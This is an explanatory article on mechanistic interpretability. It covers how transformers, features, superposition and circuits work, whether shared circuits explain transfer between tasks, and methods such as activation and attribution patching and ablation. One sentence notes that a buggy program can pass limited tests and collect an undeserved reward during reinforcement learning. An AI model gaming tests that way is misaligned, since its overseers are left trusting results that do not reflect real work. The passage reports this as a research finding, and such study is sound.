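# Shared circuits in neural networks and the transfer of skills between tasks

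## What circuits, features and transfer are

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions, and nobody assigns particular weights to particular tasks. The trained model can add, translate, write code and answer questions about law. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computation inside such networks, have found that some internal parts contribute to many of these tasks, while others matter for only one or a few.

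Training on one task also often changes how well a model does another, an effect called transfer. In some cases this may happen because both tasks use the same mechanisms inside the model, while other cases may have a different cause. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the mechanisms are.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. As the vector passes through the model, each layer adds its output to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced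 the name and describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h stands for the residual stream, a layer does two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys computed at that position and the earlier ones. Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The head then takes a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" might copy over the information that "keys" is plural, which the model needs to predict "are". Separate parameters determine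 which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them.

An MLP block works on one position at a time and computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ compares the stream with many patterns, b₁ shifts the resulting scores, and σ applies a nonlinear function to them, which in the simplest version sets every negative score to zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector from W₂ to the stream, scaled by its activation, and b₂ adds a constant vector. An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

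A model has far more neurons than components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five models, all small by current standards, which had between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. Information stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an MLP block in layer 30 can directly use the output of a head in layer 3. This makes reuse easy, because any later component can read a useful result, whatever the task. Reuse isn't inevitable, though, because a single head works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to slices that never interact.

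### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents a recognizable property of the input or the computation, such as the text being in French or a sum needing a carry. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave early examples from the image classifier InceptionV1, including a family of neurons that each respond to curves in a different orientation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behavior associated with it. It also warns that a direction that passes this test may be only one of several ways the network represents the same concept.

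Some features have a neuron to themselves, but a single neuron can also respond to several features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for something cats and cars have in common but did not find it. Images optimized to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how it works in networks small enough to solve on paper. Suppose a hidden layer with a single unit has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, each either zero or positive. The first feature raises the unit's activation and the second lowers it, so the activation is x₁ − x₂. The network decodes a positive activation as x₁ and a negative one as x₂. This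 works when only one feature is present. If x₁ is 0.8, the activation is 0.8, and if x₂ is 0.6, the activation is −0.6. But if both are present at those values, the activation is 0.2, and the network recovers a faint x₁ and no x₂.

Sharing a unit is worthwhile when the two features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 400, so the occasional interference is a small drawback compared with the benefit of representing a second feature. When features were common, the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used the unit for the more important feature and dropped the other. As features became rarer, the networks switched abruptly to sharing.

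This is a problem for anyone counting the parts that two tasks have in common. Suppose that x₁ matters for arithmetic and x₂ for the grammar of questions. Both tasks then depend on the unit, and damage to it harms both, yet they share no computation, so practice at one would give no reason to expect progress at the other. The size of the units being compared, or granularity, matters for a related reason. Li and Subramani found that six quite different tasks used mostly the same large components, while the important neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both use the block while relying on different neurons within it.

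Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to represent each thing separately. The cause hardly matters for the counting problem, since a neuron with several unrelated uses is misleading in the same way however it arose.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together produce a given behavior. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced the weights from detectors for wheels and windows to a detector for cars. In a transformer, two parts are connected if the later one uses what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers that together continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. The head that does the continuing is called an induction head.

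The parts of a circuit may be components, neurons or features, and researchers who choose different kinds of parts can find quite different circuits for the same behavior. Barez and colleagues note that circuits often capture only some of the computation behind a behavior, and that most current methods explain the choice of a single token rather than a long passage of reasoning.

Circuits let us describe more precisely what two tasks share. The tasks might share a whole circuit, as two ways of writing the same sum plausibly do. Or they might share only one part, connected to different components in each task. For example, the same attention head might copy names in a story and variable names in a program. Better copying could then help with both tasks, but a better understanding of the story would not help with the program.

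### What counts as transfer

Transfer here means either a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, or success on a new form of a task already learned. It helps to distinguish three situations, because shared parts could play a different role in each.

The most modest kind of transfer is to a new form of a known task. For example, a model that has learned to add numbers written in digits may be tested on the same sums written in words, without further training. Shared circuits are an attractive explanation for this kind of transfer, with some direct support. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found that models with 24 to 123 billion parameters used the same neurons for arithmetic problems in different formats.

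Transfer to a different task is harder to explain and matters more in practice. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one field at a time. Its score on a mathematics test rose whichever field it had trained on. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in their own field, although training on mathematics still raised the puzzle score from about 21% to 30%.

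Such transfer can also run mostly one way. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematical answers made them better at picking computer programs, while training on programs helped little with mathematics. The number of parts two tasks share is the same in both directions, so it alone cannot explain a one-way effect. The paper notes that the asymmetry agrees with earlier findings. It also reports smaller gains on code than on mathematics overall, both because a program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests and receive a reward it doesn't deserve, and because judging programs means weighing more things at once, such as edge cases and running time. How far reinforcement learning carries over in general is still disputed, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026).

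Transfer can also occur from one phase of training to the next. A language model usually goes through pretraining on a huge body of text, then fine-tuning on examples to imitate, then reinforcement learning. What it learns in one phase may make a later phase faster or more effective, or may interfere with it. Some researchers add a short phase of training on artificial data before any text, called pre-pretraining, in the hope that the model will then learn faster or better from the text.

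Transfer between tasks is easy to confuse with transfer between training phases. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems not used in the training, the original model scored 0.83. It scored 0.82 after imitation and 0.88 after reinforcement. The gain is transfer to a different task, and it came during reinforcement. The three scores don't show whether imitation helped reinforcement produce it, which would be transfer between phases. GSM8K is a useful test here because the original model already wrote its answers in the required format. On some other tests, a model can gain points just by learning how to present an answer.

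### A core, a kit or a set of specialists

Suppose further training makes a model much better at mathematics. How this affects its ability to read a contract, plan an experiment or work out why a friend is upset depends on the model's internal structure. There are three broad possibilities for that structure.

According to the general reasoning core hypothesis, one set of mechanisms does the reasoning for most kinds of problem, using separate knowledge of subjects such as law or friendship. Training on mathematics strengthens these mechanisms, so the model's other abilities should improve too, though they would fall furthest short where it lacks facts. A model that became superhuman at reasoning in one field would be most of the way to being superhuman in the others.

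In the kit picture, the network contains many narrow, reusable tools and no such center. One tool copies a pattern, another adds, and another compares two quantities. Each task uses its own selection of tools, connected in its own way. Improving a tool helps the tasks that use it, so gains are uneven and don't closely follow the boundaries between fields. Better addition might help with invoices and dates but not with geometry. Two tasks could even use all the same tools and still show little transfer, if each is hard because of how it combines them.

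If the network uses largely separate circuits for each field, gains in mathematics might carry over to physics problems that are mostly algebra, but they would shrink quickly on problems less like mathematics. Broad ability would then require training in one field after another. Han and colleagues favor a view close to this because they found largely separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning.

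Real networks may mix shared and task-specific parts. In some models, *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found some neurons that mattered for all seven tasks tested and some that mattered for only one. Sharing also varies with the type of component. In *RACE* (2026), units in the attention modules were about three times as likely as MLP neurons to be shared across three domains. So it is often useful to ask whether a given part of the network is shared or task-specific, and how much of a task's difficulty lies in that part.

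### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasts of very capable AI have to make some assumption, even if only implicitly, about how well skills transfer between tasks. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly AI might progress from superhuman coding to superintelligence. One step goes from a system vastly better than any human at AI research to one vastly better than any human at every cognitive task. They estimate that this step is about half as large as the earlier jump from matching the best human researcher to far surpassing all of them, because they expect many of the skills to transfer, especially if training environments teach general skills on purpose.

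Half a jump is a reasonable guess if there is a core, and perhaps even a cautious one, but it looks far too small if there are specialists. The kit picture gives no single figure, since the distance would depend on which tools AI research exercises. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.16 years, about two months, for the whole step, with an 80% interval from a few days to more than a century. Weak transfer is one of several things that could push the true figure toward the long end of that interval.

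However, a system that excelled at AI research could also become broad without much transfer, by designing training for each field in which it was weak. That would take time, and it would be hardest in fields where good answers are difficult to check. AI Futures (2025), the group behind a later version of the forecast, described its own conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough". The group revised the model in August 2026, with slightly earlier dates.

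## What would show that shared machinery causes transfer

Suppose that training a model on mathematics also improves its answers to physics questions, and that researchers find some attention heads the model uses for both. This overlap alone doesn't show that the training improved physics by improving those heads, because they may have been just as good before the training. In that case, the gain in physics came from somewhere else.

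*Training Humans and Machines* (2018) describes the theory of identical elements as the most widely held account of transfer in people. According to this theory, practice at one skill improves another only if the two have some elements in common. These elements are hard to observe in a person, but researchers can look for them directly in a network, and can also remove or change them.

### The claim and its rivals

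The claim is that tasks A and B use a common circuit, and that training on A improves B by improving this circuit. There are four main alternative explanations for the improvement in B. The training data for A may contain problems very similar to those in the test of B. The two tasks may use the same words or the same form of answer. Training on A may teach facts that B requires. Or it may leave the weights in a state from which the model learns almost anything faster.

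Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by removing the shared parts, resetting them to the values they had before training on A, or reusing them in a model that never trained on A. The predictions are roughly as follows.

| Cause of the gain on B | Remove the shared parts | Reset them | Reuse them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit | A and B both get worse, unrelated tasks much less | The gain disappears | B improves, or the new model learns it faster |
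| Overlapping data | Problems resembling A's data suffer most | The gain disappears on those problems | Only those problems improve |
| Shared vocabulary or format | The damage comes mainly from parts that read tokens or write answers | The gain disappears if those parts go back | No benefit once B has new tokens or a new format |
| Shared facts | Questions that need the facts get worse | The model loses the facts and the gain | Only questions that need the facts improve |
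| Better starting point | No particular part matters to both tasks | B takes somewhat longer to learn, whichever parts go back | Weights of the right size help even in scrambled order |

Removing a head is the weakest of these tests. If task B always depended on the head, removing it harms B whether or not training on task A changed the head. Resetting the head to its state before that training is more informative because it undoes only what the training changed.

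Overlapping data can be hard to spot. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training problems that match a test problem in substance but not in wording. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed flat on a related test of detective puzzles, so the gain may not reflect a general improvement in reasoning. The flat result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the puzzles to begin with. Training on texts about similar topics that didn't contain matching problems barely changed the MuSR score. None of the usual filters, used alone, removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's own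 training data.

Vocabulary is easier to control, at least in small models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a suitable experiment on the transfer of a grammatical rule from one language to another. The second language keeps the same rules but shares all, only 1,000, or none of its tokens with the first. Any transfer that remains with no overlap can't come from shared tokens. A loss of transfer would be harder to interpret, because the second language may need shared tokens to activate a circuit built for the first. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports that two-language models with any overlap transferred better than models with none, and that tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped most. This suggests that shared vocabulary can help a model use the same machinery for both languages, as well as being a competing explanation for transfer.

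A simple way to test whether shared facts explain the gain on B is to give the model from before training the relevant facts in its prompt. If it then does as well on B as the trained model, the gain probably came from knowledge of those facts.

A better starting point can explain why a model learns B faster, but not why it improves at B without any training on B. Two papers demonstrate this effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks trained on photographs and trained them further on images with shuffled pixels. Visual features could not help with these images, yet the networks still learned faster than networks with random weights. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) obtained 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining by copying only the weight statistics of a model trained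 on artificial data.

In other cases the arrangement of the weights matters a lot. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on simple artificial data, such as balanced brackets, before teaching them tasks like recall and arithmetic. Most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but changes their arrangement. So the importance of the starting point has to be measured case by case, for example by resetting chosen layers after pre-pretraining.

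### Four steps of proof

No single experiment deals with all the rivals. The case for a shared circuit is strongest when the evidence builds in this order:

1. The two tasks share more parts than chance would produce.
2. The shared parts do the same job in both tasks.
3. The use of these parts predicts where transfer succeeds and where it fails.
4. Changing the parts during training changes the transfer.

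Two tasks can share many components by chance. If a model has 1,000 components and each task depends on 300 of them, two random selections would have about 90 in common. Random selection is too easy a baseline to beat, because almost any task on text needs some of the same early processing. The overlap between unrelated tasks is a fairer baseline, whether overlap is measured as a raw count or with the Jaccard index.

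It matters that the shared part does the same job in both tasks because, with superposition, two tasks can depend on one neuron without sharing any computation. One test is to copy the part's activation from a run on task A into a run on task B and check that the output changes as it should if the part does the proposed job in both.

If a shared circuit causes transfer, it should help us predict which tasks won't benefit from training on task A, as well as which will. Suppose training on A helps two other tasks equally, but only one of them uses the circuit it shares with A. Then something else is probably responsible for the transfer, even if the circuit passed the earlier tests. The comparison is most useful when the two tasks have the same format and their training data is equally similar to A's.

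Researchers could test directly whether a shared circuit causes transfer by holding it fixed while the model trains on task A and checking whether performance on task B still improves. They would need to compare this with a run that fixes an equal number of other parts, since any such restriction can slow learning. Even if performance on B still improves, the circuit may normally cause the transfer, because a network can build a substitute when it can't change the original.

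### Networks that learned the same sum twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that a network often did not use a single mechanism for a given operation.

One method finds the weights a trained network needs for a task. It freezes the network and multiplies each weight wᵢ by a switch that is either 0 or 1. The probability that the switch is on is σ(lᵢ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training adjusts lᵢ. Every probability starts at 0.9. Training keeps the network accurate on the task while a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, pushes the switches toward 0. The final switch settings form a mask that picks out a set of weights sufficient for the task.

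In the main experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both pairs used the same operation and range of numbers, but each had its own input and output units. Csordás and colleagues found a mask for each sum and then removed every weight in the mask for a + b. In a feedforward network, accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d fell only to 94%. In an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, accuracy after the removal was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d, so both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights.

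Csordás and colleagues checked that the method could detect sharing by copying the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that nothing reaching the hidden layers distinguished the two pairs. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

Two different operations could be harder to separate than two copies of the same operation. When a network had to add or multiply using the same input and output units, removing the weights for addition cut accuracy on multiplication to 69% in the feedforward network and to 6% in the LSTM. Sharing seemed to depend more on which input and output units the tasks used than on which operations they required.

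In a further test, the network had to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged differently for each task. A new first layer could undo the rearrangement, so the network could have reused everything after it. It reused less than 20% of those weights while it had free ones available. Csordás and colleagues greatly increased the sharing by starting the masks with a preference for old weights, so reuse was possible but did not arise from training alone. They argue that reuse requires the network to bring information from different places into a common form, which is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

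A mask shows one set of weights that is enough for a task, but there may be others. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers and left all the input and output connections in place, the network still did both sums with about 90% accuracy, apparently because it contained spare mechanisms for the same job. Larger networks also tended to share less, so a percentage of sharing measured in one model is hard to apply to another.

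The double sum is still a useful reminder that a network can use different parts for two tasks that require exactly the same operation. In that case, improving the parts used for one task gives no reason to expect progress on the other.

### Networks that reused what they had learned

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found much more reuse. They trained small recurrent networks, typically with 128 or 256 units, on 15 tasks from research on cognition in humans and animals. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, stores it for a while and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. All the tasks used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which task to do.

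The networks had learned recurring patterns of activity, which Driscoll and colleagues call dynamical motifs. When a network had to remember a direction, for example, its activity settled at one point on a ring of stable states, with each point standing for a different direction. Several tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by gradually blending the instruction for one task into the instruction for another. They counted a motif as shared if its stable states moved smoothly throughout. Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs, so a shortage of units did not explain the sharing.

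Switching off a group of units harmed only some tasks. For instance, switching off a group that was active during delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delayed response.

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze their weights and trained only the connections from a new task instruction. The networks learned MemoryAnti quickly, although in a network of 256 units this training adjusts only 256 numbers and leaves more than 65,000 recurrent weights fixed.

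Earlier training on two tasks worked about as well as training on all 14 when one task involved responding in the opposite direction and the other involved memory. When the two tasks covered memory but not opposite responses, learning was slow or failed. Each condition had five networks. The two pairs of tasks had the same format and differed in only one task, so neither shared format nor a generally better starting point explains the difference well.

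Motifs also helped predict transfer across the whole set of tasks. Driscoll and colleagues left out each task in turn and measured how closely the network's activity on it resembled activity on the others. Two tasks that involved matching a pair of directions had little in common with the rest, and the frozen networks learned them less well than fully trainable networks did. A third unusual task, responding immediately in the opposite direction, was easy for both kinds of network to learn.

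This is good evidence for the first three steps and some evidence for the fourth. Driscoll and colleagues changed a network's motifs by changing its earlier tasks, so they did not change the motifs alone. They also froze the recurrent weights, so the network could do little except reuse what it had already learned. The experiment shows that reuse is enough for fast learning, but a network that could change all its weights might learn a new task in another way.

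The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Driscoll and colleagues gave every task the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues also saw more sharing under that condition. That can't be the whole explanation, since tasks with dissimilar computations had separate motifs despite their common inputs. The studies also measured sharing differently. Two computations can use the same units but different weights, so counting shared weights may reveal less sharing than comparing activity.

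### From text to images and proteins

Unlike those two studies, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) used a model trained on ordinary text. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, they tested how well a language model's machinery could serve tasks unrelated to language. They froze GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks and trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling parameters. For image classification, these made up about 0.086% of the network.

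On most of seven tasks, the frozen model did about as well as transformers trained in full. It scored 38.4% against 38% on ListOps, which requires evaluating nested operations on lists of digits, and 12.7% against 9% on classifying protein folds. Lu and colleagues suggested that language training had produced general machinery for computation.

The paper's own control experiments make the evidence less clear. They compared GPT-2's weights with random weights, and with random weights that matched GPT-2's average and spread in each layer.

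| Task | Random weights | Random, with GPT-2's statistics | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 91.7% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 61.7% | 56.5% | 68.2% |
| Protein folds | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% |

The weights' statistics alone account for about three quarters of the advantage over random weights on ListOps and almost nine tenths on handwritten digits. On photographs, the statistics alone made performance worse, so the benefit there must have come from the arrangement of the weights. The same method of transfer therefore seems to have worked for different reasons on different tasks.

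The comparison with full training was unreliable because Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, for nearly all the tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of rates. On photographs, a transformer trained from scratch scored 77.8% and the frozen language model 66.3%. The frozen model scored lower on all four tasks, although it still beat frozen random weights on each. Some transfer from language was therefore real, but much of the case for a universal engine had depended on comparing the frozen model with a poorly tuned one.

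Lu and colleagues also found that, in a task that required comparing two strings of bits, frozen attention heads pretrained on text attended to the correct pair of bits. This does not establish that the heads were reusing a skill learned from text, because a network with random frozen heads showed a weaker version of the same pattern and also solved the task perfectly. To show that a language circuit was responsible, someone would have to identify particular heads, establish what they do in text, and find that removing them eliminates the advantage over random weights.

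## Finding the parts of a network that a task depends on

To find out which parts of a model contribute to a task, researchers usually start with a task narrow enough to measure in a single prediction. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task in which the correct answer is one token.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible but need different answers.
3. Choose a metric, a number that measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer.
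4. Score every part of the network by its effect on the metric.
5. Keep the parts with the highest scores.
6. Check that the model needs these parts and that they are enough without the rest.

Subject-verb agreement is a typical task. A model should predict "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so comparing them picks out the parts of the network that handle that difference and leaves out most of the general processing of English.

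The usual metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends metrics of this kind because different parts' effects on logits mostly add together. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. The choice of metric can change which parts look important. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject stood out much more with probability than with logit difference.

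### Activation patching

Activation patching directly measures the effect of one part of the model, using three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, then on the corrupted prompt, and stores the activations from both. The third run repeats the clean prompt but replaces one part's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The model then computes everything after that part as usual. If the logit difference falls, the model's output depended on the information that this part carried.

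Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the right answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both signal that the subject is plural, and either signal is enough. Corrupting one head in the clean run does little, because the other still works, but restoring one head in the corrupted run brings back the right answer. If the model needs both signals, corrupting one head is enough to lose the right answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

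Researchers can also patch an edge, the connection from one component to a later one, so that only the later component receives the changed activation. This is more precise but takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges, and testing each one requires a separate run for every pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a is a part's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt and m the metric, then

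estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every part.

The estimate fails when a small change and a large change have different effects. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tiny model has three parts, A, B and C, each with a single number as its activation, and its logit difference is

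m = A + min(B, 3.5) + 0.5C − 3.5

Raising B above 3.5 makes no difference. The logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the corrupted one.

| Part (invented numbers) | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient on clean prompt | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | True effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2.5 |
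| C | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution patching estimates A's effect correctly but gives zero for B, because lowering B slightly from 6 has no effect. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five points, B is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (1 − 6) = −2.

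*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a version for edges called EAP-IG, which computes gradients on five blends of the two prompts' token vectors. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as those found by plain attribution patching. The gap was large on subject-verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave a high score to one essential edge, from the token vectors to the first MLP block.

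Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients were better at picking out the few most important edges, though they did not consistently reduce the total error in the scores. Real patching still did better in some cases, such as the indirect object task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went out and John gave a drink to someone, and should predict "Mary". With logit difference as the metric, circuits from both fast methods recovered about 60% of the model's performance, while those from real patching soon passed 80%.

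### Checking the result

High scores for individual parts don't guarantee that the parts work as a circuit. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers run the clean prompt, leave the circuit alone and replace everything else with corrupted activations. They then compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result. In the invented example, keeping only A gives a logit difference of 1.5 and a faithfulness of 3/5.5, or about 0.55. Keeping both A and B gives a faithfulness of 1.

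To test whether a task needs the circuit, researchers remove it and leave the rest of the network intact. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so the result has to be compared with the effect of removing other parts. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples and kept the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then compared removing this set with removing a random set that had the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the circuit usually did more damage, but the difference was small on a task that involved evaluating logical expressions, even though the same parts kept appearing across examples.

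Necessity tests can also miss parts that serve as backups. When researchers remove an important head, other heads may take over its job, even though removing any one of these backups alone would have had little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the known backup heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while a ranking based on removing heads in combination scored at least 0.94. If two tasks share a backup head, tests that remove one head at a time could therefore leave it out of both tasks' circuits.

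### Components, neurons or features

Components are the easiest units to work with because there are few enough to patch one by one, and a task tends to use the same ones from one example to the next. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuit for a whole task typically covered 89% of the components in the circuit for a single example, but only 4% of the neurons. However, a single component can do many unrelated things, which is a drawback.

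Tracing a task to individual neurons gives more detail. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP, a method related to attribution patching that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients.

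They also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the group carried the intermediate step, although changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the model's top answer.

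A neuron can still respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by approximating an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of a feature. The directions usually far outnumber the dimensions of x, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given input. For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani used autoencoders with about 16,000 directions for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. The resulting circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, and removing them did similar damage.

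Researchers can use a transcoder to describe what an MLP block computes. It learns to predict the block's output from its input, again through features that are mostly inactive. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

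The interpretability company Goodfire tested this approach on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to a later year in the same century. The graph contained features that favored larger numbers, including one that also responded to prices and measurements. Different tasks could plausibly share a feature like that.

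But the graph did not match the known neuron circuit very well. The neurons favored years later than the prompt's starting year, while some of the most influential features favored large numbers almost regardless of it. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year ended in 11. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain some of the difference. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the original network.

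Using features also requires training an autoencoder or transcoder, which may leave out a lot. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the autoencoders failed to explain between 6% and 53% of the variation in the residual stream, depending on the layer. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, which would change the measured overlap between two tasks even though the model is the same. I would therefore use features to suggest what two tasks share, then check the suggestion by intervening in the original network.

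### What counts as removing a part

To remove a part's contribution, researchers have to replace its activation with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on a different prompt, as activation patching does. Some researchers add random noise instead.

Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, while mean and resample ablation preserve whatever stays the same across the prompts. In the invented example, C has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, but setting it to zero lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.

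Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in a tiny transformer built to carry out a known program. One edge carried information about token positions, which the program needed. Zero ablation destroyed this information, but resample ablation left it intact because positions don't vary between prompts. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. Zero ablation may therefore make two tasks appear to share more of the network, because it includes parts that almost any task requires.

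A published circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating edges instead of whole components, the typical score rose well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average partly reflected high and low scores canceling out.

The choice of ablation matters less in some experiments. When Li and Subramani repeated their removals with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy for components had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zero ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation to activation patching because mean ablation produces much more complete circuits, but acknowledges the objection that averages can put a model in a state it would not normally reach.

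### When two methods find different circuits

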